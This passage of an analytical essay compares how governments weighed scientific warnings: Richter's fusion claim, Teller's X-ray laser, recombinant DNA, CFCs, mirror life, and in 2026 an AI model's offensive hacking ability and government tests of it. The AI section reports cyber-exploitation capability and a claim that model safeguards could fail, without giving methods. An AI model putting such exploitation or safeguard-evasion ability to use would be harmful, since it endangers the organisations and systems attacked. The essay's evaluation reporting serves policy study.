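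Early in 1949 a fire damaged Richter's first laboratory. He blamed saboteurs, demanded a more secure site and travelled abroad, which Perón's government took as a threat to leave. The government gave him an island in a Patagonian lake, and the construction caused a national shortage of bricks and cement. Physics Today's *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work* describes his funding as "a blank check". In 1950 Perón created an atomic energy commission and made himself its president and Richter one of its two other leaders, so it could not review the project impartially.

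Richter reported success on 16 February 1951 and repeated the experiment for members of the commission. A week later a technician suggested that a tilted photographic plate had accidentally produced the crucial measurement. Richter refused to run the experiment again and ordered his staff to dismantle the apparatus. Perón announced the achievement to the press on 24 March anyway, and predicted that energy would be sold in containers the size of a milk bottle.

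Perón awarded Richter a medal, but most foreign physicists did not believe Richter's claim. George Thomson, who had chaired the MAUD Committee, thought it was exaggerated. Hans Thirring, a physicist in Vienna, put the chances at 99 to 1 that the explosion had occurred only in the imagination of "a crank or a fraud". Edward Teller said that Richter sounded like a genius in one line and crazy in the next.

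### Four days on the island

Perón's own officers eventually changed his mind. Colonel González, a friend of Perón's, oversaw the project. He consulted Gaviola and then assembled a group of professors and others, who expressed grave doubts, according to Puglisi, writing for Argentina's Centro Naval. In February 1952 González told Perón that either he or Richter had to go, and Perón accepted González's resignation. His successor, the naval captain Pedro Iraolagoitía, soon complained too and persuaded Perón to order an investigation.

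The panel's five members were a priest, two engineers, Iraolagoitía and José Antonio Balseiro, a 33-year-old Argentine physicist whom the government had called back from England. They watched Richter's demonstrations from 5 to 8 September 1952. Balseiro reported that fusion would need a temperature of about 40 million degrees, while Richter's apparatus could reach 100,000 at most. Richter's radiation detectors responded whenever he set off an electric discharge, even with no fuel present. The detectors that the panel had brought showed very little.

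Luzuriaga (2005) notes in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive* that Balseiro needed only order-of-magnitude calculations to show that Richter's method could not work. The American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer had reached much the same conclusion from newspaper articles in 1951. Perón could therefore have had a sound opinion years earlier if he had asked for one.

Richter was allowed to reply, but two other physicists judged his answer inadequate. In November soldiers occupied the island and found that many of the instruments were not connected to anything. Physics Today's *End of a Project* relayed a newspaper report that all 300 workers had been dismissed.

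Estimates of the cost vary widely. One from the time was 62.5 million pesos, or about $15 million. The letter in Physics Today gives $300 million in mid-1950s dollars, but another account gives the same figure in 2003 dollars, so the letter may have the wrong year for its prices.

The government called the project a fraud. Mario Mariscotti, who interviewed Richter at length for a book, thought Richter was capable of great self-delusion. Whether Richter was dishonest or deluded doesn't affect how we should judge his evidence, because an honest inventor with a faulty detector would have shown Perón the same thing.

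### Teller's letters

Teller had joined Szilard in lobbying the US government about uranium in 1939. He later led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In the 1980s Livermore was studying an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The idea became more important after March 1983, when President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His government then set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence.

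Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme and was responsible for the laser, complained that Teller and his protégé, Lowell Wood, were giving senior officials "overly optimistic and technically incorrect" information. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated. Its report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), quotes many of the disputed statements.

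In December 1983 Teller told George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that the laser was ready for engineering and that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, meaning that the measured values were close to those predicted. Woodruff drafted a letter to Keyworth that replaced this phrase with "solid qualitative agreement" and explained that many physics questions remained open. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send it. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

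A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, mainly about a much more powerful version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Super-Excalibur was then mostly theoretical, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion.

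Woodruff drafted a reply to this as well, calling it "not impossible, but very unlikely" that Livermore would ever develop such a weapon. He added that even the original Excalibur would not reach its goal that century without more money. Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter, this time because it discussed budgets, and suggested that he speak to Nitze instead.

Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours but left him nothing in writing. He had earlier met Keyworth, but he never discussed the laser with McFarlane and could not get a meeting with William Casey, the CIA director, whom Wood had briefed in April 1985. Part of Wood's briefing relied on test results that Livermore later found to be wrong.

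Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. The dispute became public two years later, when a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI released the complaint he had made to the University of California, which managed the laboratory. In the Los Angeles Times article *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), a university official called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion".

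### What GAO found

GAO partly vindicated Teller. Most of the statements Woodruff objected to were similar to statements in Livermore's official presentations, including some of Woodruff's own. In a January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth and other officials, Woodruff had described two of three test results as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Soon after Teller's letters about Super-Excalibur, Woodruff and his colleagues also began to mention its goal to officials. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate.

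However, GAO asked only whether Teller had departed from Livermore's official statements, not who was right. This was a weak test because the laboratory had its own reasons for optimism. GAO also didn't check the official records for anything like the claim about the desk-sized weapon. When a congressional committee asked Batzel about that claim in 1986, he said there were no data to support it. He later told GAO there were no data refuting it either.

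Most of the scientists who gave GAO an opinion thought Super-Excalibur was "conceivable or not impossible" within a few years, a view Woodruff could have shared. An official deciding what to fund needs to know how likely something is, and "not impossible" describes nearly anything that does not break a law of physics.

The evidence favours Woodruff on whether the laser was ready for engineering. George Miller, his successor, told GAO that it had not been ready in 1983 and still was not in 1988. The government ended the programme in 1992, according to SpaceNews.

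In 1989 Congressman Pete Stark demanded that GAO retract its report, calling it misleading and biased. GAO refused. It acknowledged that some of the scientists might have since changed their minds, but said it had accurately reported what they told it at the time, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*.

### How much the claims influenced missile defence

Journalists and historians disagree about how much Teller influenced Reagan. The journalist Robert Scheer argued in a reply to a reader (*The Whistle Blower*, Los Angeles Times) that Reagan based his hope for a shield on the X-ray laser, which Teller had promoted to him in the autumn of 1982. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* gives more credit to McFarlane and Admiral James Watkins, who arranged for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to brief Reagan in February 1983. *Remembering Reagan and SDI*, by the historian Westwick (2008),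 adds that Reagan had probably heard about new ideas for missile defence from several sources by 1980, and that Teller was frustrated that he could not see the president until September 1982.

The White House papers suggest that officials valued Teller's support more than they trusted his judgment. In a November 1983 memorandum (Reagan Library, *Teller, Edward Meeting with Poindexter 11/29/1983*), Keyworth warned that Teller's commitment to X-ray lasers "tends to constrain his objectivity". Four days later another official wrote that Teller had an "obsession" with the lasers but called his public backing for missile defence "essential".

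A few hours before Teller met Reagan in June 1985, Keyworth told the White House chief of staff that Wood had made "rather startling claims" and that the laser's feasibility was uncertain (Keyworth, 1985, *Dr. Edward Teller’s Visit With the President*). McFarlane received a copy. Keyworth wrote that the government had deliberately kept the laser out of SDI's "limelight", partly because it was nuclear and could be used to attack first. He expected Teller to ask for $50–80 million for the next year's tests and thought the Department of Energy should pay.

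History News Network's *Rethinking Reagan* uses the same memorandum to argue that SDI was a cover for developing the X-ray laser. That reading is strained, because Keyworth recommended keeping the two separate and treating the laser as a hedge against a Soviet breakthrough.

Teller probably strengthened Reagan's belief that missile defence was possible. His specific claims about the laser had less effect. They helped Livermore win research money, but the government never made the laser the centre of SDI.

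### Persuasive and reliable evidence

The table compares the two false claims with the two true ones that the British government accepted fastest.

| Claim | Who could check it early on | Whether critics reached the deciding officials | Who ran the tests | Who gained if officials believed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1940–41 | Physicists at several universities | Yes, and Tizard was himself a doubter | Several laboratories, including an American one | The physicists' research groups |
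| Radar, 1935 | The scientists on the Tizard Committee | Yes, and Dowding insisted on a test | Watson-Watt's team, with the committee's secretary watching | Watson-Watt's team |
| Richter's fusion, 1948–52 | Almost nobody outside his laboratory | Not effectively until 1952 | Richter, until the panel arrived | Richter and Perón |
| X-ray laser, 1983–85 | Scientists with security clearance | Some of them, though Woodruff never sent his two letters correcting Teller | Livermore | Livermore and Teller |

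Someone stood to gain in every case, so self-interest does not separate the true claims from the false ones. Secrecy doesn't either, because the MAUD Committee and Richter both worked in secret. But the committee's members could argue with one another and send hard questions to outsiders such as G. I. Taylor, while Richter used secrecy to keep other physicists away from his apparatus.

A memorable figure does not make a claim more likely to be true. Teller described Super-Excalibur as the size of a desk, and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum estimated that a bomb would need one pound of uranium. Both were wrong about how small a decisive weapon could be, but Frisch and Peierls had asked the government to check their figure. The case for a bomb survived when the MAUD Committee raised the estimate at least fifteenfold. Admitting uncertainty does not by itself make a claim reliable, since Teller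 also wrote that Super-Excalibur would need "considerable luck".

Evidence that persuades officials to act is reliable if they would probably have seen something different had the claim been false. Radar's first test met this standard partly by accident. The bomber missed the radio beam on its first run and the screen showed nothing, so the observers had reason to think the later signals came from the aircraft. Richter's detectors responded with or without fuel, so his demonstration would have looked much the same whether or not fusion had occurred. No one had tested Teller's claim about the desk-sized weapon in a way that could have shown it to be false.

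Officials can apply this standard without understanding the physics. They can ask what result would count against a claim, and whether someone with no stake in it has looked for that result with their own instruments. They can also ask for the strongest critic's objections in writing, since Teller's letters could circulate among officials who had never heard Woodruff speak. George Dacey, who investigated Woodruff's complaint for the Department of Energy, thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had documented his views more fully.

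These checks can also rule out a true claim. Hülsmeyer's ship detector failed its second trial in Rotterdam, although its principle was sound. A single failed test is a reason to look for the fault before giving up.

### What a false alarm costs

False claims waste money and can crowd out better proposals. As long as Perón believed Richter, Gaviola had no chance of winning support for a more realistic atomic programme.

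Neither case shows officials distrusting the next messenger after a false claim, another harm that people who warn governments often worry about. Richter's claim helped other fusion researchers. Spitzer dismissed it, but it set him thinking about how fusion might work. He then used the publicity to interest the US Atomic Energy Commission in a "magnetic bottle" for hot gas, and received $50,000 within two months of Perón's announcement. His first device was ready in the autumn of 1953, according to ITER's *Proyecto Huemul*. Britain and the Soviet Union also became more willing to fund their researchers, whose earlier requests had drawn little interest. These governments may have been receptive because none of them had lost money on Richter. But even in Argentina, Balseiro succeeded with his proposal for a physics institute that would reuse the island's equipment.

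Teller and Wood also kept their influence. In 1987 they proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a system of thousands of small interceptors in orbit, and SDI's managers adopted it in the late 1980s. Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, reports that all three Brilliant Pebbles tests between 1990 and 1992 failed to some degree. Years of false death-ray claims had likewise not stopped the Air Ministry from asking Watson-Watt about such a weapon in 1935.

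False warnings may still make officials less likely to believe people who bring later ones. Officials who ignore a warning because of an earlier false one may never write down the reason, and two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

In the American case, the person most clearly harmed was the critic, Woodruff. He said that after he resigned, Batzel downgraded him to an entry-level analyst's job. He later ran Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, but said he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him. A week after GAO published its report, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited the laboratory and told reporters that such disputes should be "fought out inside the lab". "I put my money on Dr. Teller," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Other scientists at Livermore could reasonably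 have concluded that correcting an exaggerated claim was riskier than making one.

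## Warnings that asked governments to restrain a technology

Watson-Watt, Richter and Teller all offered a government something it wanted. Other scientists have asked governments to hold a technology back. Bohr and Szilard tried this in 1944 and 1945, when the atomic bomb was nearly finished, and failed. Three later groups warned at an earlier stage of development or about a less valuable technology. Two of them did so in 1974, one about genetic engineering and the other about gases that might damage the ozone layer. The third warned in 2024 about "mirror life", a kind of organism that nobody can yet make.

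### Why restraint is harder to ask for

Officials cannot observe the harm that successful restraint prevents, such as an epidemic that a cancelled experiment would have caused. By contrast, the Air Ministry could watch a radar station detect an aircraft.

The costs of restraining a technology are much easier to see than the benefits. The costs fall on particular companies and laboratories, which know what they would lose and have good reason to object. The benefits are spread thinly over everyone else, including people not yet born. No part of the government is waiting for the result the way Dowding was waiting for a method of detecting bombers.

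Fear of Germany made officials more willing to pay for an atomic bomb, but a foreign rival can also make governments less willing to restrain a technology, because giving it up can look like a pointless sacrifice if another country may continue. In *Mirror Life* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, the analyst Todd Kuiken noted that an American moratorium might encourage scientists to move to countries without one.

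The messenger usually cannot offer a full demonstration, because that would be the disaster itself.

### Recombinant DNA and the researchers' pause

In 1973 biologists joined pieces of DNA from different species and copied them inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of those who heard about it at a conference that summer worried that the new combinations might infect people, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate. The Academy "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists", according to Time's *Doomsday*, by choosing one of them, Paul Berg of Stanford University, to lead the inquiry. Berg had already given up an experiment of this kind.

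In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science* urging scientists everywhere not to start two types of recombinant DNA experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards". They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and had more to lose from a pause than almost anyone.

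As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. Szilard's campaign to keep fission research out of the journals had gone less smoothly, but he had wanted physicists to keep quiet about a whole field for as long as the danger from Germany lasted. Berg's group asked for much less, and only until a meeting a few months away.

NIH had its committee by October. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers' summary, reports that the participants were particularly concerned with whether to end the pause. They decided that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait.

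The historian Luis Campos told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that Asilomar was "incredibly messy and human", though people often remember it as a model of scientists governing themselves. He said the participants did not get down to guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability. NIH issued its rules in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

That was quick, but NIH did not need much persuading. Biomedical scientists ran it, and it could attach conditions to its own grants without asking Congress for a law. The pause probably helped by showing that the people who most wanted to do the experiments took the danger seriously. It probably also gave researchers a stronger reason to want rules soon than most industries facing regulation have, because they had agreed not to resume the experiments without some.

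The pause had less influence on politicians. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was still worried enough to ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and over the next two years members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the guidelines to them, but none passed. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and by then the risks looked smaller than they had in 1974. NIH relaxed the rules from the end of 1978.

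The researchers therefore persuaded a sympathetic agency to adopt rules they had largely worked out themselves. Nothing in the episode suggests that a voluntary pause alone would have persuaded a government that had to pass a law or confront an industry.

### The ozone layer before and after the hole

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, had to contend with an industry when they warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground. In June 1974, Molina and Rowland predicted that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the earth from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Although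 nobody had measured any loss of ozone, the two chemists called for an end to the release of CFCs.

DuPont, the largest producer, replied that this was an unproven theory and that the government should wait for measurements. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, but it did not specify what evidence it would accept. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists the ozone debate among several in which industry used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

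The American government acted against CFCs before measurements showed ozone loss. A federal task force found cause for concern in 1975, and the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the underlying chemistry the following year. In March 1978 the government banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. In Think Global Health, two of the scientists who later warned about mirror life cite ozone as a case where policymakers acted only after the damage was done. They overlook the spray-can ban, which came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

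However, officials had acted on the prediction only where doing so was cheap. Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to other propellants, some of which cost less, or to simple pumps. Many customers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no comparable substitute, so the government did not restrict their use of CFCs. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits, but the proposal lapsed under President Reagan. Newer calculations put the eventual loss of ozone lower, and DuPont cut back its search for alternatives. CFC use outside spray cans kept growing.

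In May 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No one had predicted a loss so large or sudden. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

The Montreal Protocol is hard to classify as a response to either a prediction or an observation. The negotiators knew about the Antarctic ozone hole, but scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused it. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements in the month the Protocol was signed. Officially, the negotiators set the hole aside and relied on forecasts of a gradual worldwide loss of ozone, but the hole probably influenced them anyway.

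The later decision to eliminate CFCs clearly followed observations of ozone loss. In March 1988 a large scientific review found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase them out completely.

American producers had already begun to support international limits in 1986, partly because substitutes now looked feasible and partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them alone. A treaty would impose the same limits on their European competitors.

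### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins and DNA could in principle exist in mirror-image form, but living things almost always use only one version. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the other. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria might fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked among people, animals and plants.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a warning by 38 scientists, appeared in *Science* in December 2024. The scientists thought that someone might be able to build a mirror organism within 10 to 30 years. They wrote that nobody should build one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

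Some of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had earlier wanted to build one. Ornes describes a workshop in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation and chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, one of the participants. The foundation made two grants that year, totalling nearly $4 million. Glass later realised that the workshop had included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

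Meanwhile, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was studying the risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group of specialists treated the danger as a hypothesis and tried to refute it. Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, joined them and changed her mind.

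This history makes the warning more credible than a statement from long-standing opponents would have been. But Adamala and her colleagues gave up less than Cohen and Boyer, who in 1974 stopped experiments they could have done that month. The goal Adamala's group abandoned was at least a decade away.

They also prepared officials before publishing because, as Glass told Ornes, they "were trying to not blindside anybody." In the second half of 2024 they briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, American research funders, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments, and they reached the Chinese government indirectly.

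### How institutions responded to the mirror-life warning

Governments have mostly responded with studies and advice. In January 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain would restrict public funding for mirror-life research. The minister, Patrick Vallance, began his answer by calling engineering biology "a critical technology for the UK", according to Parallel Parliament's *Molecular Biology* (2025). An expert roundtable that month advised officials to distinguish mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, from anything that can reproduce. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarises the discussion, states that it is not government policy.

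International bodies have been more direct. UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February 2026, identified few foreseeable benefits "beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions". *Mirror Life*, published a month later by the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible.

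Many officials and advisers evidently believe the warning, but none of these responses has legal force or substantial funding, so none is a commitment.

The people who raised the alarm about mirror life also started some of the institutional discussions about it, so officials should not count all of those discussions as independent judgments. Scientists who gave the warning helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit whose backers include Coefficient Giving. The Fund asked the US National Academies to hold the workshop whose proceedings appeared in 2026. It also provides the secretariat for an international group, with several Chinese members, that is drafting policy recommendations (the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). Arranging a review does not determine its result, and at least one speaker at the workshop thought it premature to identify measures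 for reducing the risk.

Several scientists dispute the danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in the wild. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that they would escape the immune system and expects several common antibiotics to work on them. WHO expects only a few to work. Researchers can settle part of this disagreement without making an organism, by testing how immune systems and antibiotics act on mirror molecules.

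People who think a catastrophe unlikely can still agree not to build mirror bacteria, because hardly anyone needs them. They find it harder to agree on whether to restrict complex mirror components that could make medicines more efficiently but would also bring a living mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, wants that work to continue. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the *Science* warning, argues that regulators should not "draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach would then be dangerous. Oehm's rule would restrict work that laboratories already do, and governments have not yet had to decide whether to accept that.

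The argument that a country must develop a technology because its rivals might may also be weaker here. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so. It is hard to imagine anyone giving that advice about the atomic bomb in 1940. The advice makes sense for an organism that would endanger its makers as much as their enemies, although Kalra and colleagues accept that someone might wrongly believe it could be controlled.

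### What took the place of a military customer

| Warning | What the scientists wanted to stop | What could continue | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Two types of experiment, until scientists had assessed the hazards | Other research, and later most of the paused work under safety rules | NIH guidelines after 23 months |
| CFCs, June 1974 | The release of CFCs | Under the first ban, refrigeration, air conditioning and other uses | US spray-can ban after 45 months, Montreal Protocol after 13 years |
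| Mirror life, December 2024 | The creation of mirror organisms | Work on mirror molecules | Studies and advice in the first two years |

None of these warnings had a military customer, so something else had to make officials willing to act. Messengers who spoke against their own interest may have helped in two cases. Such messengers were not necessary, since Molina and Rowland had no stake in CFCs and still won a national ban. The responses to the other two warnings placed very little burden on governments, so they do not show what such messengers can achieve when the burden is high.

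The evidence for the importance of substitutes is better. In 1978 the same government, given the same prediction, banned CFCs in spray cans but allowed them in refrigerators. The two uses differed in other ways, but the most obvious difference was how hard it was to do without CFCs. The biologists of 1974 had a substitute of sorts in safer laboratory conditions. For mirror life, WHO thinks chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine, so nobody would need bacteria to produce them.

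A specific, limited request also helped, because officials could agree to it without judging a whole field. Berg's group named the experiments it was worried about and said what would have to happen before the work could resume. The mirror-life group also said that new evidence could change its advice.

Governments can satisfy a limited request and leave most of the danger in place. After the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, many Americans assumed the ozone problem was solved, while the CFCs in their refrigerators and air conditioners continued to leak. A worldwide promise not to build a mirror organism could reassure people in the same way if laboratories remained free to develop everything needed to make one.

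## How evidence of AI capabilities reached governments, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have warned governments about products they had already built and hoped to sell, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror life were describing something nobody could yet make. Officials can test these AI products, which they could not do with an atomic bomb in 1940, but usually only if the developer gives them access.

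The warnings of 2023 contained almost no claims that governments could test. On 30 May several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no estimate and no specific request. The same year Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, reportedly briefed White House officials on how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and brought a box of test tubes to illustrate this. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered biological risks, though it is unclear how much the briefing influenced it. Britain's main response was AISI, which The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces to a meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of the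 same three companies. Sunak recalled them saying that AI was accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". The meeting took place on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, so the statement cannot have prompted it. Sunak announced the institute in November. Largely on the word of the three executives, he had committed money and staff to a body that could check such claims.

By 2026 officials were receiving more specific evidence, and they responded to it much faster.

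| Date | Messenger | What officials received | First public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic, then AISI | Anthropic's account of a model's hacking ability, then AISI's own tests | US officials met bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, and British ministers wrote to businesses eight days later |
| June 2026 | A private company | A report that the safeguards on two Anthropic models could fail | US export controls, which ended on 30 June |
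| 29 November 2026 | AISI | A four-page letter on AI that helps to build AI | The prime minister quoted it to Parliament the next day |
| Early December 2026 | Several AI companies | Discoveries that affect some encryption now in use | US agencies issued a joint statement and urged faster upgrades |

### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. The company said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could secure important software before other developers had similar models.

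That same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others.

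This looks much faster than the Air Ministry's response to Watson-Watt, but Anthropic had discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials before the announcement. Without the date of the first briefing, nobody outside can tell whether the government took days or weeks. Many of the bankers were also already in Washington for their trade association's meeting, which made it easy to gather them at short notice.

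The regulators were also well prepared to hear this warning. For years they had made banks hold capital against losses from events such as cyberattacks, and the Federal Reserve had examiners who knew how banks operated. The regulators didn't have to understand how Mythos worked or decide whether Anthropic had exaggerated a little. Banks would have been wise to follow the advice anyway, and passing it on cost the government almost nothing.

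The US government had reasons to distrust Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was challenging the label in court, and that week an appeals court refused to suspend it. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the officials were worried about the financial system and that the meeting had nothing to do with the dispute. If so, the warning persuaded officials despite these reasons for distrust.

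Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back probably made its claim more believable, because companies do not normally turn away customers. The molecular biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 had sent a similar signal. But it is not clear how voluntary Anthropic's restraint was. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that the company had agreed to delay the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". A delay the government had asked for would be weaker evidence of what Anthropic believed. Anthropic's sacrifice was also limited, because some of the world's largest businesses were using the model and many more had now heard of it.

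The concern quickly spread to other countries. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. The central banks were all reacting to the same company's announcement, and probably to one another, so their meetings were not separate confirmations of the danger.

### What AISI measured

Within days AISI published the results of its own tests. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks in a set of self-contained hacking exercises. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

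The second test is harder to interpret than the first but more useful. A model that makes frequent mistakes can still solve many short exercises, but a single mistake can end a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, a model that got each one right 95 per cent of the time would finish fewer than one attempt in five. Finishing three in ten would take about 96 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are illustrative, but they show that a small gain in reliability can make a model much more likely to finish a long task.

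The ten attempts also varied widely around the average of 22 steps. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three attempts, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed overall, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. An official who heard only "22 out of 32" might think the model always stops about two-thirds of the way through.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By the usual statistical standard, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. This imprecision mattered less because the most important question was whether the model could finish at all, and no model that AISI had tested before had done so. American officials had likewise acted in 1941 despite a very wide range of estimates for the critical mass of uranium.

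On 15 April the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to the country's business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats*, they explained that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise. They presented a technical finding as one about the supply of skilled labour, which any executive could follow. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar appeal in the *Financial Times*.

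*Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), from the trade association techUK, links the letter to AISI's finding that Mythos had substantially more offensive ability than any model the institute had tested before. Ministers might well have written to businesses without the tests, since by then Mythos was news around the world and other governments had reacted. But AISI gave them a reason to write that did not depend on Anthropic's word. It could do this within days because the government had set it up more than two years earlier. In 1940, by contrast, Tizard had to assemble a committee before anyone could begin to check the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

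### The sceptics' case

A sceptic could accept all of AISI's figures and still think the alarm excessive, because the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, a limitation that AISI acknowledged. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder. AISI had shown that Mythos could break into a poorly defended network, but large banks spend heavily on defending theirs.

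Bloomberg found that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned a financial institution, although one mentioned that an attacker might be able to read data from a victim's bank. Bessent and Powell reasonably inferred a danger to the financial system from a danger to software in general, but nobody had tested that inference.

Sceptics could also point out that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is very good advertising. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its chosen partners could try the model, and the partners had reason to stay on good terms with the company giving them early access. Richter had also kept outsiders away from the apparatus that supposedly proved his claim.

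Commercial interest is the weakest of these objections, because AISI ran its own tests and had nothing to sell. The lack of defenders is more serious, because it leaves open how much damage Mythos could have done to an organisation with good security, which the banks most needed to know. The companies with early access were also using the same abilities to repair software, so even an accurate measurement of Mythos's abilities would not have shown whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

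Later in the year, the change that ministers had told businesses to prepare for arrived. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase supported the officials who had taken the warning seriously, although it does not show what Mythos could have done in April.

### Export controls in June

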